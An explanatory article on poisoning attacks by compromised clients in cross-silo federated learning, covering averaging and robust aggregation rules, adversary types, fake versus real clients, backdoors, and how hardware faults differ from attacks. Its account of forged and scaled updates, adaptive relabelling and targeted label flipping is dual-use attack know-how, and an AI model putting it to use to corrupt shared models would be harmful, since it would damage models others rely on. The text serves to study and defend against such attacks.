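# Data poisoning by compromised clients in cross-silo federated learning

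## How cross-silo federated learning works

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by several parties, without gathering the data in one place. Each party trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends a central server only the resulting changes to the model. The server combines these changes into a better model, sends it out again, and the cycle repeats. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had in mind mobile phones, which hold photographs and typed messages that their owners would rather not upload.

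Organisations soon became interested in federated learning too. A hospital may not be allowed to give its patients' scans to another hospital, and a drug company does not want to show its unpublished chemistry to a competitor, but both could benefit from a model trained on everyone's records. In *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues (2019) called this variant "cross-silo", a silo being an organisation that keeps its data in-house, and called the variant with phones "cross-device".

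Keeping the data apart creates a security risk. The server never sees the records, so it cannot check whether they are genuine or correctly labelled. It receives long lists of numbers, from which it builds the shared model. If an attacker corrupts one participant's data or systems, the damage can reach the model that all the other participants use.

### One training round

Suppose ten hospitals want a model that tells whether a chest scan shows a tumour. Each hospital has 1,000 scans, which its own radiologists have labelled "tumour" or "no tumour". Each hospital is a client, meaning a participant that trains on its own data and reports to the server. The model is a list of numbers, called parameters, often many millions long, and $w_t$ denotes this list at the start of round $t$. Each round has four steps.

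1. The server sends the current global model $w_t$ to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains that model on its own scans. The software takes the scans in small batches, works out for each batch $b$ how the prediction error $\ell$ would change with each parameter, and moves all the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the error: $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. With batches of 50 scans and five passes over the data, a hospital takes 100 such steps per round.
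3. Each hospital subtracts the model it received from the model it ended up with. The difference, $\Delta_k$ for hospital $k$, is its update, and the hospital sends it to the server.
4. The server averages the updates, giving each a weight in proportion to the number of records behind it, and adds the result to the global model.

In symbols, with $K$ clients, $n_k$ records at client $k$ and $n$ records in all,

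$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k .$$

McMahan and colleagues wrote the formula for whole models rather than differences, which is equivalent because the weights add up to one. In the example, $n$ is 10,000 and each hospital has a weight of 1,000/10,000 = 0.1.

The weights are justified because, if each client took just one step per round, computed on all of its data at once, the weighted average would equal the step that a single computer would take on the pooled 10,000 scans. Training for many steps between averages loses this exact match, but it let McMahan and colleagues use 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication. They also showed that averaging separately trained networks can fail. When they trained two small networks from different random starting points, each on 600 images of handwritten digits, the average of the two performed badly. When both networks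 started from the same point, the average did better on the full training set than either of them. This is why every hospital starts each round from the same global model.

An attacker can exploit the fact that the formula is a plain sum. If one hospital's update is wrong by some amount $e$, the new global model is wrong by $0.1e$, and the formula sets no limit on how large $e$ may be. The hospital's weight matters just as much. If one hospital held 9,000 scans and the other nine held 1,000 each, its weight would be 9,000/18,000, or one half. In the next round, the nine honest hospitals start from the damaged model and their training tends to pull it back, but the compromised hospital also takes part in that round and can damage the model again.

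### Silos compared with phones

Most research on attacks against federated learning transfers poorly between the cross-silo and cross-device settings, because they differ in nearly everything an attacker depends on. The figures below come from Kairouz and colleagues and from *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), a critical study of how well such attacks would work in deployed systems.

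| | Cross-silo | Cross-device |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | 2 to 100 organisations | thousands to about 10 billion devices |
| Taking part in one round | all, or nearly all | typically 50 to 5,000 devices |
| Taking part over time | every round | often once per model |
| Identity | the server knows each client by name | the server keeps no client identifiers |
| Failures during a round | few | 5% or more of the devices |
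| Data per client | large | about 50 to 1,000 examples |

Cross-silo federations have few clients, so each one makes up a larger share of the total. One compromised hospital in ten is 10% of the federation, and one compromised silo in 100 is still 1%. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that an attacker could realistically corrupt the data on 0.1% of phones or less, but cross-silo federations are too small for a nonzero share that low. The attacker also benefits because a silo contributes to every round and receives every version of the global model, whereas a phone may receive one version and never be contacted again.

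Known identities and contracts make attacks harder. An attacker might register thousands of fake participants on an open network of phones, but could not quietly enrol thousands of fake hospitals. Shejwalkar and colleagues add that silos are bound by contract and have professionals to maintain their software, and conclude that the more invasive kinds of attack are unlikely in this setting. They argue this from how organisations behave and did not measure it. Contracts give members strong reasons not to cheat, but do much less to stop an intruder the member doesn't know about.

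Medical silos can hold much less data than the entry for data volume suggests. Shejwalkar and colleagues picture silos as large corporations with ample computing power and very large datasets. Deutsche Telekom's *Sovereign connectivity for medical research* (2026), however, mentions a feasibility study on finding multiple sclerosis lesions that used 512 MRI cases from three institutions, or about 170 each. A thousand scans per hospital is therefore a reasonable working figure. With a smaller dataset, an attacker has to corrupt fewer records to change a given fraction of it.

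### Federations at work in 2025 and 2026

One of the better documented cases of cross-silo federated learning is in drug discovery. Nine pharmaceutical companies belong to the AI Structural Biology Network, according to *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*, a web page by Apheris, the software company that operates the network. Members choose which projects to join. In the first project, AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda jointly trained OpenFold3 on more than 20,000 confidential structures. The model predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and of the molecules that attach to them. A second project, with AbbVie, AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson, is under way and aims to predict how tightly small molecules bind to their targets.

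*A new operational standard for industrial federation*, by Apheris, the operator of the first project, describes a real run that was close to the textbook round but differed in some ways. All five companies took part in every round, and the server could not average until the slowest had reported. It averaged after every ten training steps, much more often than in the hospital example. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that silos do not drop out. In this project, a company that was not ready had to wait for the next training cycle, and a failure at one site would have stopped all five.

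Before training began, each company vetted the federation's software and then checked its own data against a specification that all five had agreed on. Nobody else could check the data, because the structures never left their owners. This is a sensible way to catch differences in format and quality between honest partners, but it protects against an intruder inside one of the companies only as well as that company's own controls do.

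The resulting model performed well, as far as outsiders can tell. The business magazine Inc. Russia reported that it gave highly accurate predictions for more than half of 1,056 test structures, compared with about a third for the original OpenFold3. The magazine also reported that the work had not yet been peer reviewed and that independent researchers could not freely test the model.

The Cancer AI Alliance consists of four American cancer centres: Fred Hutch, Dana-Farber, Memorial Sloan Kettering and Johns Hopkins. Fred Hutch (2026) reported in March that they were trying out their platform on eight pilot projects. One is meant to predict which patients with cancer in the bones should have radiation early, before a fracture or a compressed spine. Each centre trains the model on roughly 70% of its own de-identified records, sends the resulting parameters to a central location for merging,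 and later tests the merged model locally on the remaining 30%.

Banking is at an earlier stage. Swift (2025), the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, ran experiments with 13 financial institutions. In one experiment, participants trained a shared model to detect anomalous transactions, and it caught twice as many known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. But the ten million transactions were artificial, and Swift planned to use real ones in a second phase.

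Real federations can have fewer members than the ten hospitals in the example. If all members count equally, each update has a weight of 0.2 in a federation of five and 0.25 in a federation of four.

### Rules for combining the updates

The server combines updates using a formula called its aggregation rule. Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote in 2021 that working applications used only the plain average. Researchers have proposed many other rules, known as robust aggregation rules, which are meant to limit the effect of a minority of bad updates. Four of them come up often.

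Suppose ten hospitals are training a shared model. For one of its parameters, nine honest hospitals send changes of 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, and the tenth sends −11. The plain average is (9 − 11)/10 = −0.2, so a single hospital has reversed the direction in which the parameter moves.

The coordinate-wise median sets each parameter to the middle value among the clients, or to the mean of the middle two if the number of clients is even. Here it gives 1.0.

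The trimmed mean is also computed separately for each parameter. The server sorts the $K$ clients' values, drops the $m$ largest and the $m$ smallest, and averages the remaining $K - 2m$, where $m$ is the number of compromised clients the rule is meant to tolerate. With $m = 1$, the server drops the values −11 and 1.2, and the result is 0.975.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues devised, looks at whole updates instead of single parameters. It gives each update a score, the sum of its squared distances to the $K - m - 2$ other updates nearest to it:

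$$s_k = \sum_{j \in N_k} \lVert \Delta_k - \Delta_j \rVert^2 ,$$

where $N_k$ is the set of those nearest neighbours. The server adopts the single update with the lowest score and discards the rest. With ten hospitals and $m = 1$ each update has seven neighbours in its score, and in the calculation above Krum would choose one of the hospitals that sent 1.0. Throwing away nine hospitals' work is wasteful, so a variant called Multi-Krum repeats the selection and averages the updates it has picked, in this case up to five of them.

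Norm bounding leaves every client in and limits how far each can push. The server measures the length of an update, $\lVert \Delta_k \rVert$, and if it exceeds a threshold $\tau$ shrinks the update to that length:

$$\Delta_k \leftarrow \Delta_k \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert}\right).$$

It then averages as usual. With $\tau = 1.5$, the −11 becomes −1.5 and the average is 0.75, which is too low but has the correct sign.

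A value of −11 among values near 1 is an easy case. Had the tenth hospital sent 0.8, all four rules would have treated it like any honest update, and rightly, since one of the honest hospitals also sent 0.8. Hospitals with unusual patients send unusual updates, and a rule that uses only the numbers cannot distinguish these from poisoned ones. Small federations are also harder to protect. Krum requires $K$ to be greater than $2m + 2$, so a group of four cannot use it to guard against even one bad member, and a trimmed mean over four clients leaves only two values to average.

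### Kinds of attack

A compromised client is one whose contribution an adversary controls, wholly or in part, whether or not the organisation knows. In data poisoning, the adversary corrupts the client's training data, but the client still runs the prescribed training correctly. For example, someone relabels a hospital's tumour scans as healthy, and the hospital's own software computes an update from the false labels. In model poisoning, the adversary alters the training procedure or the update itself, so the update that reaches the server need not correspond to any set of scans.

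Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack is meant to lower the model's overall accuracy, so that the hospitals' model misses more tumours and raises more false alarms for all kinds of patients. A targeted attack is meant to cause errors only on chosen inputs, such as scans showing one rare kind of tumour. A backdoor is a targeted attack triggered by a feature or mark in the input, such as a small pattern in the corner of a scan. The model can still work as well as before on scans without the mark.

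## What counts as a compromised client

If a client follows the rules, its update is $\Delta_k = T(w_t, D_k)$, where $D_k$ is its records and $T$ is the training procedure the members agreed on. The client is compromised when an adversary controls some or all of that update. The adversary may replace some or all of the records in $D_k$ with false ones, change $T$, or ignore both and make up a $\Delta_k$.

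An adversary here means a person or organisation that tries to make the model worse, or to make it err in a way that suits them. Kairouz and colleagues likewise reserve the term "adversarial attack" for alterations "designed to somehow degrade model performance", so accidents do not count, however harmful. A client is compromised even if the adversary controls only part of it. A hospital is compromised if a stranger has relabelled 20 of its 1,000 scans, or if its own directors ordered the relabelling. Shejwalkar and colleagues cover both situations when they describe compromised clients as "owned or controlled by an adversary".

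This definition is narrower than ordinary usage in one way. If an intruder copies each global model from a hospital's computer to learn about patients elsewhere, a security officer would call that computer compromised. But the intruder hasn't changed the hospital's update and so has poisoned nothing, and Kairouz and colleagues treat such spying as a separate subject. The definition is also wider than ordinary usage, because a client counts as compromised if someone intercepts and alters its update on the way to the server, even if nobody has tampered with anything inside the hospital. The definition excludes corruption of the server itself, because whoever controls the server can rewrite the model directly and needs no client.

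### Who controls the contribution

*Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) divides adversaries into participants, servers and outsiders. It assumes a participant controls its whole local training, down to the learning rate and batch size. These categories are too coarse for organisations, which employ people, buy services and take in records from the public, so it is more useful to separate adversaries by what they control. A labelling contractor, for example, can corrupt a hospital's update without access to the training software.

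| Adversary | What it can see | What it can change | For how long | Does the organisation know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation's management | every global model, its own records and updates | records, labels, software, updates, the reported number of records | every round | yes |
| An employee | whatever the job gives access to | anything from a few labels to the whole update | until colleagues notice or the employee leaves | no |
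| An outside intruder | the records, or every global model too, depending on how far the intruder gets | records and labels; from the training computer, also software and updates | until someone discovers the intrusion | no |
| Patients or customers | their own records, perhaps the finished model's answers | the records they supply, seldom the labels | as long as the organisation takes in new records | no |
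| A supplier of data or labels | the material it handles | that material, perhaps for several members | the length of the contract | no |
| A fake organisation | every global model | everything it sends | every round | it is the adversary |

A management that decides to cheat has the most power, and can even lie about how much data it holds. The server weights each client by the number of records it reports, and has to trust that number. If ten hospitals hold 1,000 scans each and one reports 9,000, its weight rises from 0.1 to 0.5. Shejwalkar and colleagues expect silos to inspect their data and throw out poisoned sets much larger than the average client's, but that check works only when the silo is honest.

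How much damage an employee can do depends on the job. A radiologist can mislabel the scans she reads, and the engineer who runs the training can do nearly everything that management can. For phones, Shejwalkar and colleagues mention being an insider at the app's maker as one of the more plausible ways to control a tenth or more of the clients. They add that such a person would probably control the server as well, which the usual assumptions rule out. In a federation of ten hospitals, a single well-placed employee of one hospital controls a tenth of the clients without needing the server.

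An outside intruder may reach only the archive where a hospital keeps its scans. Such an intruder can change labels but cannot see the model. The effect can outlast the intrusion, because the hospital trains on the same archive in every round and the false labels affect every update until someone corrects them. Shejwalkar and colleagues warn that the effect of poisoning a client only once, before training starts, may quickly fade. That is plausible for a phone that takes part once, but much less so for a silo that keeps training on the same bad records.

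Patients and customers have the least access, but the documented cases of real poisoning most resemble attacks they could make. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, describes several in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to mislead its spam filter. Others submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that classifies suspicious files, which then began to misclassify that family. Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day. None of these systems was federated, but in each case an honest operator took in records from people it did not control. The attackers also relied on the systems continuing to learn after release. Customers could exploit a bank that retrains every month on new payments in a similar way, but patients could not do this to a hospital that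 trains once on old scans.

The public usually cannot choose the labels. A patient has no say in what the radiologist writes, so any poisoning by a patient would have to be clean-label, meaning that each label looks correct to an inspector. Bank customers have more influence over them. If a fraud ring pays itself through shops that it owns and never disputes a payment, the bank will record each payment as legitimate. The ring is an adversary only if it does this to mislead the model. People also lie to hospitals and banks for other reasons, and a patient who understates how much he smokes does not make the hospital a compromised client.

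One supplier can compromise several clients at once. If a contractor labels scans for four hospitals in a federation of ten, one dishonest manager at the contractor compromises four clients without breaking into any of them. Software suppliers are even harder to guard against. NIST describes an attacker who tampers only with the random numbers used in dropout, a common technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. By choosing which parts to switch off, the attacker can lower accuracy on selected classes, even if every record at the client is genuine.

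### Four axes of capability

Kairouz and colleagues describe attackers along five axes. Four of these apply to a single compromised client. The other, the ability to coordinate, matters only if there are several attackers.

The attack vector is the route by which an attack enters, which can be the client's data, its update, or the inputs to the finished model. Altering the inputs, which Kairouz and colleagues call evasion, needs no compromised client because it happens after training. For example, an attacker might alter a scan just before it is fed to the model.

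Model inspection is how much of the model the attacker can see. A black-box attacker cannot inspect the parameters. A "stale whitebox" attacker has seen an old version, typically because it controlled a client in an earlier round. A white-box attacker can inspect the parameters directly. Kairouz and colleagues did not say where white-box access arises in the first version of their survey, from December 2019, but in the later monograph they added that it can occur in cross-silo settings, and among phones if the attacker has access to a large pool of devices likely to be chosen. It can occur in cross-silo settings because every silo receives every global model.

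Participation rate is how often the attacker can inject something, which for a silo can be in every round.

Adaptability is whether the attacker can change the attack as training proceeds. A static attacker fixes the attack before training begins, like a data provider who hands over a bad dataset. A dynamic attacker watches the model and responds, for instance by relabelling more scans when the previous batch had too little effect. Kairouz and colleagues remark that adaptability matters little unless the client takes part more than once.

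These axes are not independent, and Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that very few combinations make sense in practice. Two vectors (data or update), two levels of knowledge (none or white-box) and two modes (once or repeatedly) give eight kinds of attacker, of which they keep two. One poisons data once, before training, without seeing the model, and the other sees the model and forges updates throughout training. They discard the attacker who sees the model and poisons only data, because anyone with that much access would forge updates instead, which is the stronger method.

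This argument is persuasive for phones, since an attacker would have to break into many devices to see the current model. It is less persuasive for silos, because every member is sent the model. A hospital might have to run software that the other members have audited and can check is unchanged. Its management could still open each new global model, see which tumours it recognises least reliably, and relabel those scans before the next round. Shejwalkar and colleagues left out this kind of attacker, who poisons only data but sees the model and adapts in every round. Any list made for organisations should include it.

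### Why one silo can matter more than one phone

Kairouz and colleagues write that an adversary with only one client "may be insignificant" among devices but could have "enormous impact" among silos. They give this as an example without working it out, but a rough calculation shows what they mean.

Take 100 million phones, of which the server picks 5,000 at random in each of 1,000 rounds, all with equal weight. A given phone has about a 5% chance of ever taking part. If it does, its weight in that round is 1/5,000, or 0.0002. One hospital in ten has a weight of 0.1 in all 1,000 rounds. Adding up a client's expected weight over the whole of training gives

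$$\text{phone: } R \cdot \frac{n}{N} \cdot \frac{1}{n} = \frac{R}{N} = 0.00001, \qquad \text{hospital: } \frac{R}{K} = 100,$$

where $R$ is the number of rounds, $N$ the number of phones, $n$ the number that the server picks per round and $K$ the number of hospitals. The number picked per round cancels out. The hospital has ten million times the phone's expected weight, simply because there are ten million times as many phones as hospitals.

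"Insignificant" needs two qualifications. First, a phone that can forge its update can also multiply it by 5,000, which cancels its small weight unless the server limits the size of updates. Second, Cao and Gong (2022) point out in *MPAF* that a compromised phone can do serious damage if the server happens to pick it near the end of training, when few rounds remain for honest clients to repair the model. This is unlikely for any one phone, but they argue that security concerns the worst case. A compromised silo does not need this luck because it takes part in every round, including the last. Regular participation also helps it keep a backdoor in the model, since NIST reports that models forget most backdoors if the compromised clients do not take part regularly.

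The calculation measures a compromised client's opportunity to do damage but is a poor guide to the damage itself. A hospital with a tenth of the weight might send a poisoned update that barely differs from an honest one, but an attacker who uses that weight well could have an "enormous impact".

### Fake clients and real ones

The compromised clients described so far have mostly been genuine members, but researchers disagree about whether attackers would use genuine members at all. Cao and Gong think that creating fake ones is much cheaper. An attacker who takes over real phones must get past their anti-malware software or pay for access to already infected phones, and then avoid detection on each device. The attacker could instead run many copies of free software that imitates an Android device on one computer, and fully control them all.

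The invented phones have no genuine data, and the attacker knows nothing about the system beyond the global models that the server sends out. Cao and Gong designed an attack that needs no more than this. The attacker picks a useless model $w'$, for example one with random parameters, and in every round each fake client sends

$$\Delta = \lambda\,(w' - w_t),$$

with a large $\lambda$. This pulls the global model towards $w'$. Cao and Gong fixed the target so that the attacker's pushes would add up over many rounds instead of cancelling out. With 10% fake clients, the attack cut accuracy on one dataset by 32%, although the server used the trimmed mean and knew exactly how many fakes to allow for.

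In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) build on the same assumption and call injecting fake clients more realistic than compromising genuine ones, giving the example of a laptop that simulates smartphones. They also tested Cao and Gong's attack and found that its updates partly cancel out across rounds, even though its target is fixed. On images of handwritten digits, more than 35% of the values in a fake client's update changed sign from one round to the next.

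Shejwalkar and colleagues take the opposite view. They assume that a working system keeps out mass fake registrations, and say that a provider facing millions of fake accounts should fix that problem before deploying federated learning. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, try to settle the disagreement by identifying the systems each side has in mind. One side assumes that attackers control less than 1% of the clients, all of them real, which fits well-protected services such as Google's keyboard, Apple's Siri or the Chinese bank WeBank. The other assumes more than 10% fake clients, which fits poorly secured platforms or a model trained on the users of a social network. They place a mixed attacker between these extremes, who takes over a few real devices, such as security cameras, trains a generative model on their data, and uses the synthetic data to make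 fake clients more convincing.

This dispute mostly does not apply where members are vetted companies and hospitals. Cao and Gong mention a group of pharmaceutical companies among the users of federated learning, but every fake client in their cost argument is an emulated device, and an attacker cannot emulate a drug company that has premises, staff and a signed contract. The difference in numbers also disappears, because an attacker controls 10% of the clients whether it adds one fake hospital to nine real ones or compromises one of ten real ones. Either attacker would see every global model and take part in every round.

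The remaining difference is that an intruder in a real hospital can use real scans to work out what an honest update looks like before sending a dishonest one, while an impostor has to guess. But vetting confirms that an organisation exists and does not show that its records are genuine. In the OpenFold3 project each company checked its own data, so an impostor that had been admitted would have checked its own fabricated data. An organisation can also mix real and synthetic data. A small clinic with 50 genuine scans could generate another 950 and join as a member with 1,000. It would pass any identity check, although 95% of its data would be synthetic. If the clinic only wants to look larger than it is, this is misrepresentation, but a clinic that designs the synthetic scans to mislead the model is compromised, whether or not it is also called fake.

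Surveys sometimes make such categories look more separate than they are. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya et al., 2025) lists Byzantine attacks, poisoning and Sybil attacks side by side. In a Sybil attack, the attacker joins under invented identities. "Sybil" describes how the attacker got in, "poisoning" describes what it corrupts, and "Byzantine" describes how little the defender assumes about what a client may send. An attack that used an invented clinic with relabelled scans would fit all three terms.

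### Hard cases

A client is compromised only if someone meant to mislead the model. A hospital whose overworked radiologists label many small tumours as healthy tissue is not compromised, but it would be if someone had bribed them to make exactly the same mistakes, even though its update would be identical. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that untargeted attacks and arbitrary system failures look the same to a detector. Kairouz and colleagues put honest faults under a separate heading, and give the example of software that inverts the pixels of an image, a fault the server cannot detect directly. Raj P V and colleagues instead put malicious actors and "structural conditions" into one class of threats to performance. Their grouping makes sense for protecting the model's accuracy, but the distinction matters when someone has to decide whether to retrain the radiologists or report them to the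 police.

A member that sends useless updates to avoid the work of training is harder to classify. Researchers call this free-riding. The easiest method is to return the global model unchanged, which is an update of zero. With ten equal members, this shrinks the average step to nine tenths of what the other nine would have produced, so training slows down but keeps its direction. Random noise would do more harm. Raj P V and colleagues count free-riders among the threats to performance, next to poisoning, while Cao and Gong call free-riding "orthogonal" to model poisoning. A free-rider cheats and fully controls its own update, but it does not want to spoil a model it hopes to use. It is therefore not compromised by the definition here, though the other members may still want to expel it.

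A bank that distorts its data for commercial advantage wants the model to make mistakes. For example, several banks might train a shared model to predict which borrowers will default. One of them lends profitably to restaurants, and labels some of its reliable restaurant owners as defaulters. The shared model then overestimates the risk of lending to restaurants, and the other banks turn them away. The bank has knowingly poisoned the data, and it counts as a compromised client even though nobody has broken into its systems.

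The bank receives the same damaged model as everyone else, but it still has the true labels and can use them to correct its own copy. Adapting a shared model to one client's data is a standard technique called personalisation. Shejwalkar and colleagues caution that it cannot rescue a badly corrupted model, so the bank would have to alter its data only slightly. Small changes would also help it escape notice. In one of their examples, a provider whose model reaches 78 to 82% accuracy never learns that 85% was possible and assumes the lower figure is the best available.

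A bank that leaves its restaurant loans out of its training data still uses only true records and runs its software correctly. It is compromised if it omits the loans so that the model will misjudge restaurants, which is poisoning by deletion, but not if it omits them to protect a trade secret. The other members could not tell which motive it had from its update. They could, however, agree beforehand on which records each member must include, so that the question becomes whether the bank complied rather than why it omitted the loans.

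A silo counts as compromised even if an attacker controls only part of it, for example by poisoning 2% of its records. In a hospital with 1,000 scans, that is 20 scans, or 0.2% of the 10,000 scans in a federation of ten hospitals. Poisoning so few scans is unlikely to lower overall accuracy, and NIST notes that label flipping may need a large percentage of the training data to do so. NIST also describes attacks on a subpopulation, meaning one recognisable group of cases, for which the number of poisoned records need only be proportional to the size of the group. An attacker who mislabels 20 of the hospital's 25 scans of a rare tumour corrupts 80% of its data on that tumour. Requiring a minimum percentage of poisoned records would therefore exclude some of the attacks that matter most.

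Because the definition sets no minimum share of records that the adversary must control, a count of compromised clients can mislead. If a labelling contractor poisons 2% of the scans at each of ten hospitals, every client is compromised, but 98% of the data is still sound. Rules such as Krum and the trimmed mean assume that most clients are honest, so they lose their justification here, although the average update may still be quite good. If an intruder instead controls the whole of one hospital, only a tenth of the clients are compromised, but that hospital's update can be anything. A proper description of an attack therefore includes both the share of clients that are compromised and the share of records that the adversary controls at each.

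### Comparison with the NIST taxonomy

NIST mentions compromised clients without defining the term. Under the heading of model poisoning, it says that compromised clients can send malicious updates to poison the global model. A hospital with correct software but relabelled scans would come under data poisoning, where NIST describes an attacker who controls a subset of the training data, with no mention of clients. A reader relying only on NIST's usage might conclude that poisoned data does not make a client compromised.

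The difference comes from what each scheme classifies. NIST classifies attacks by the stage of learning and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. It lists six capabilities: control of training data, of the model, of test data and of source code, limits on control of the labels, and the ability to query the model. This list makes two useful distinctions that the attack vector of Kairouz and colleagues does not. It separates a patient, who supplies a record but not its label, from a contractor who sets the labels, and it separates an attacker who rewrites the training software from one who forges an update. But NIST describes control of training data as inserting or modifying samples, which leaves out deletion. Its scheme also leaves out how long the attacker stays and whether the organisation knows. These omissions matter little when one company trains a model alone, but members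 of a federation need this information to decide whom they can ask for help.

The two agree on intent. NIST defines attacks on a model's availability and on its integrity as "deliberate interference", which excludes errors by the overworked radiologists.

Kairouz and colleagues also differ from NIST in how they describe what an attacker knows. In their terms, a hospital that receives every global model has white-box access because it can read the parameters. NIST reserves "white-box" for full knowledge of the system, including the training data, so it would class the hospital as a gray-box attacker because the hospital cannot see the other members' records. Anyone who reads that a defence withstood white-box attacks should check which definition the testers used, since an attacker who has seen every member's data is much stronger than any single silo would normally be.

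## How hardware faults and honest errors differ from an attack

A hospital can send a damaging update by accident. Its hardware may be defective, its software may misread the scans, or its radiologists may have mislabelled some tumours. Most defences treat such accidents and attacks alike, an approach that goes back to research on fault-tolerant computers around 1980.

### The Byzantine model

In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) asked how a computer system can keep working when a broken component sends conflicting information to the others. They pictured the components as generals of a Byzantine army, camped around an enemy city and able to communicate only by messenger. The loyal generals must all agree on the same plan, and a few traitors, who "may do anything they wish", must not be able to make them adopt a bad one.

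Three generals cannot reliably agree on a plan if one of them is a traitor. Suppose a lieutenant hears "attack" from his commander, and then hears from the other lieutenant that the commander ordered a retreat. He cannot tell which of them is lying. Lamport and colleagues proved that reaching agreement despite $m$ traitors takes at least $3m + 1$ generals, unless the messages carry signatures that nobody can forge.

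*The Byzantine Generals Problem* uses treacherous generals as a metaphor for malfunctioning processors. A designer cannot list every way a processor might fail, so it is safer to build a system that survives even a processor that acts like an enemy. Lamport later wrote that his main reason for publishing the paper was to give the problem its new name.

A federation with an honest server has an easier problem because each hospital reports only to the server. A hospital cannot tell different hospitals different things, so the two-thirds rule does not apply. Researchers kept the assumption that a bad participant may send anything. They also kept the median, which Lamport and colleagues had suggested as one way for a general to combine the values he receives. Lamport's group argued that a few traitors can sway a majority vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case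 neither plan is a bad one. This argument does not carry over to machine learning, because hospitals with different patients are often divided over a parameter's value, and small changes to millions of parameters can add up to a bad model.

When Blanchard and colleagues designed Krum in 2017, they counted software bugs and biased local data, as well as attackers, among the causes of Byzantine failure. A guarantee against arbitrary behaviour covers all of these. But a defender who relies on it prepares for a cunning opponent even when the problem may be a worn-out chip, which behaves in fairly specific ways.

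### Silent data corruption

Silent data corruption occurs when faulty hardware produces a wrong result without an error message. Facebook, now Meta, began investigating it in 2018. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) reports hundreds of processors with confirmed corruption in a fleet of hundreds of thousands of servers, or very roughly one in a thousand. Radiation can cause such errors at random, but Facebook's engineers also found repeatable errors that came from particular chips.

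*SiliFuzz* (2021) describes a tool Google built to find such chips. The tool generates tests, runs them on many machines and looks for processors whose results differ from the rest. The paper distinguishes electrical defects from logic bugs, which affect every chip of the same design.

Training a large language model uses thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) for months, so even rare faults occur. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites six interruptions that Meta attributed to silent corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two while it trained Gemini. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a detector run for 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs.

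That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. If ten hospitals each trained on eight GPUs for 1,000 hours, they would use 80,000 GPU-hours in total, and at ByteDance's rate the chance of at least one incident would be about 4%. Hospitals probably screen their hardware less carefully than ByteDance does, so their risk may be higher, but silent corruption is still likely to be rare in a small federation.

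Screening new GPUs isn't enough, because faults can develop as they age. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs, also at ByteDance. Tests before deployment had caught only a quarter of the faults, and 40% appeared about a year after deployment. When the GPUs repeated the work that had exposed their faults, some gave wrong results every time, and others as rarely as once in 100 million repetitions.

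Engineers tended to suspect the software first. In one case they restarted training ten times from the same saved model. The prediction error rose sharply in six of the runs, but at different points, whereas a software bug would normally cause the rise at the same point each time. They eventually took the machines offline and confirmed that a GPU was defective.

Ma and colleagues measured the effect of such hardware on models by training identical models on 15 defective machines and on healthy ones. They compared the gradients, the lists of numbers used to calculate each training step. The error was at most 5.1% of the length of the true gradient, and on the median machine it never exceeded 0.8%. When they trained models from scratch, the prediction error looked the same as on healthy hardware, although the parameters slowly drifted apart. But during fine-tuning, the further training of an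 already trained model for a particular task, the prediction error of a model on one defective machine jumped near the end. That model then answered none of the test questions correctly, compared with 91% for the model from the healthy machine.

### Crashes, broken pipelines and wrong labels

Defective chips cause only a minority of honest failures. Kairouz and colleagues discuss others, such as clients that fail to report, faults in the software that prepares the data, and noisy data.

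A crash is the easiest of these problems to handle because everyone can see it. If one hospital in ten sends nothing, the server can wait or average the other nine updates with a weight of 1/9 each. The cause of the crash may be harder to see. Zheng and colleagues describe a GPU that corrupted one step of a calculation, so the program stopped a few lines later with an error message that pointed to correct code.

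Faults in data preparation, such as software that inverts the pixels of every scan, are harder to detect. The labels are right and the training runs as prescribed, but the hospital's update trains the model to find tumours in inverted scans. The server cannot inspect the scans, so Kairouz and colleagues suggest training a generative model across the clients, with privacy safeguards, and using its synthetic images to reveal the fault. The hospital's own staff can more easily look at the scans directly, but someone has to alert them to a possible fault.

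Noisy labels are common even in careful organisations. Kairouz and colleagues expect silos to clean their data, which is unlikely to happen on phones, but cleaning won't remove a radiologist's errors of judgement. Random errors affect few examples of a rare class. At the hospital with 1,000 scans, 25 of which show a rare tumour, staff who mislabel 20 scans at random will mislabel an average of 0.5 rare-tumour scans, whereas an attacker could use all 20 wrong labels on them. Real mistakes fall somewhere in between, because radiologists are most likely to miss rare tumours.

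### Five points of comparison

| | Hardware fault | Bug or labelling mistake | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | none | none | lower accuracy, or errors of the attacker's choosing |
| Dependence between clients | usually none | strong if clients share software or a contractor | none, or as much as the attackers arrange |
| Adaptation to the defence | none | none | possible |
| Persistence | irregular, but returns on the same chip | every round until someone fixes it | until the attacker leaves or, with poisoned data, until someone corrects the records |
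| Resemblance to honest updates | anything from exact to absurd | often close | as close as the attacker can make it |

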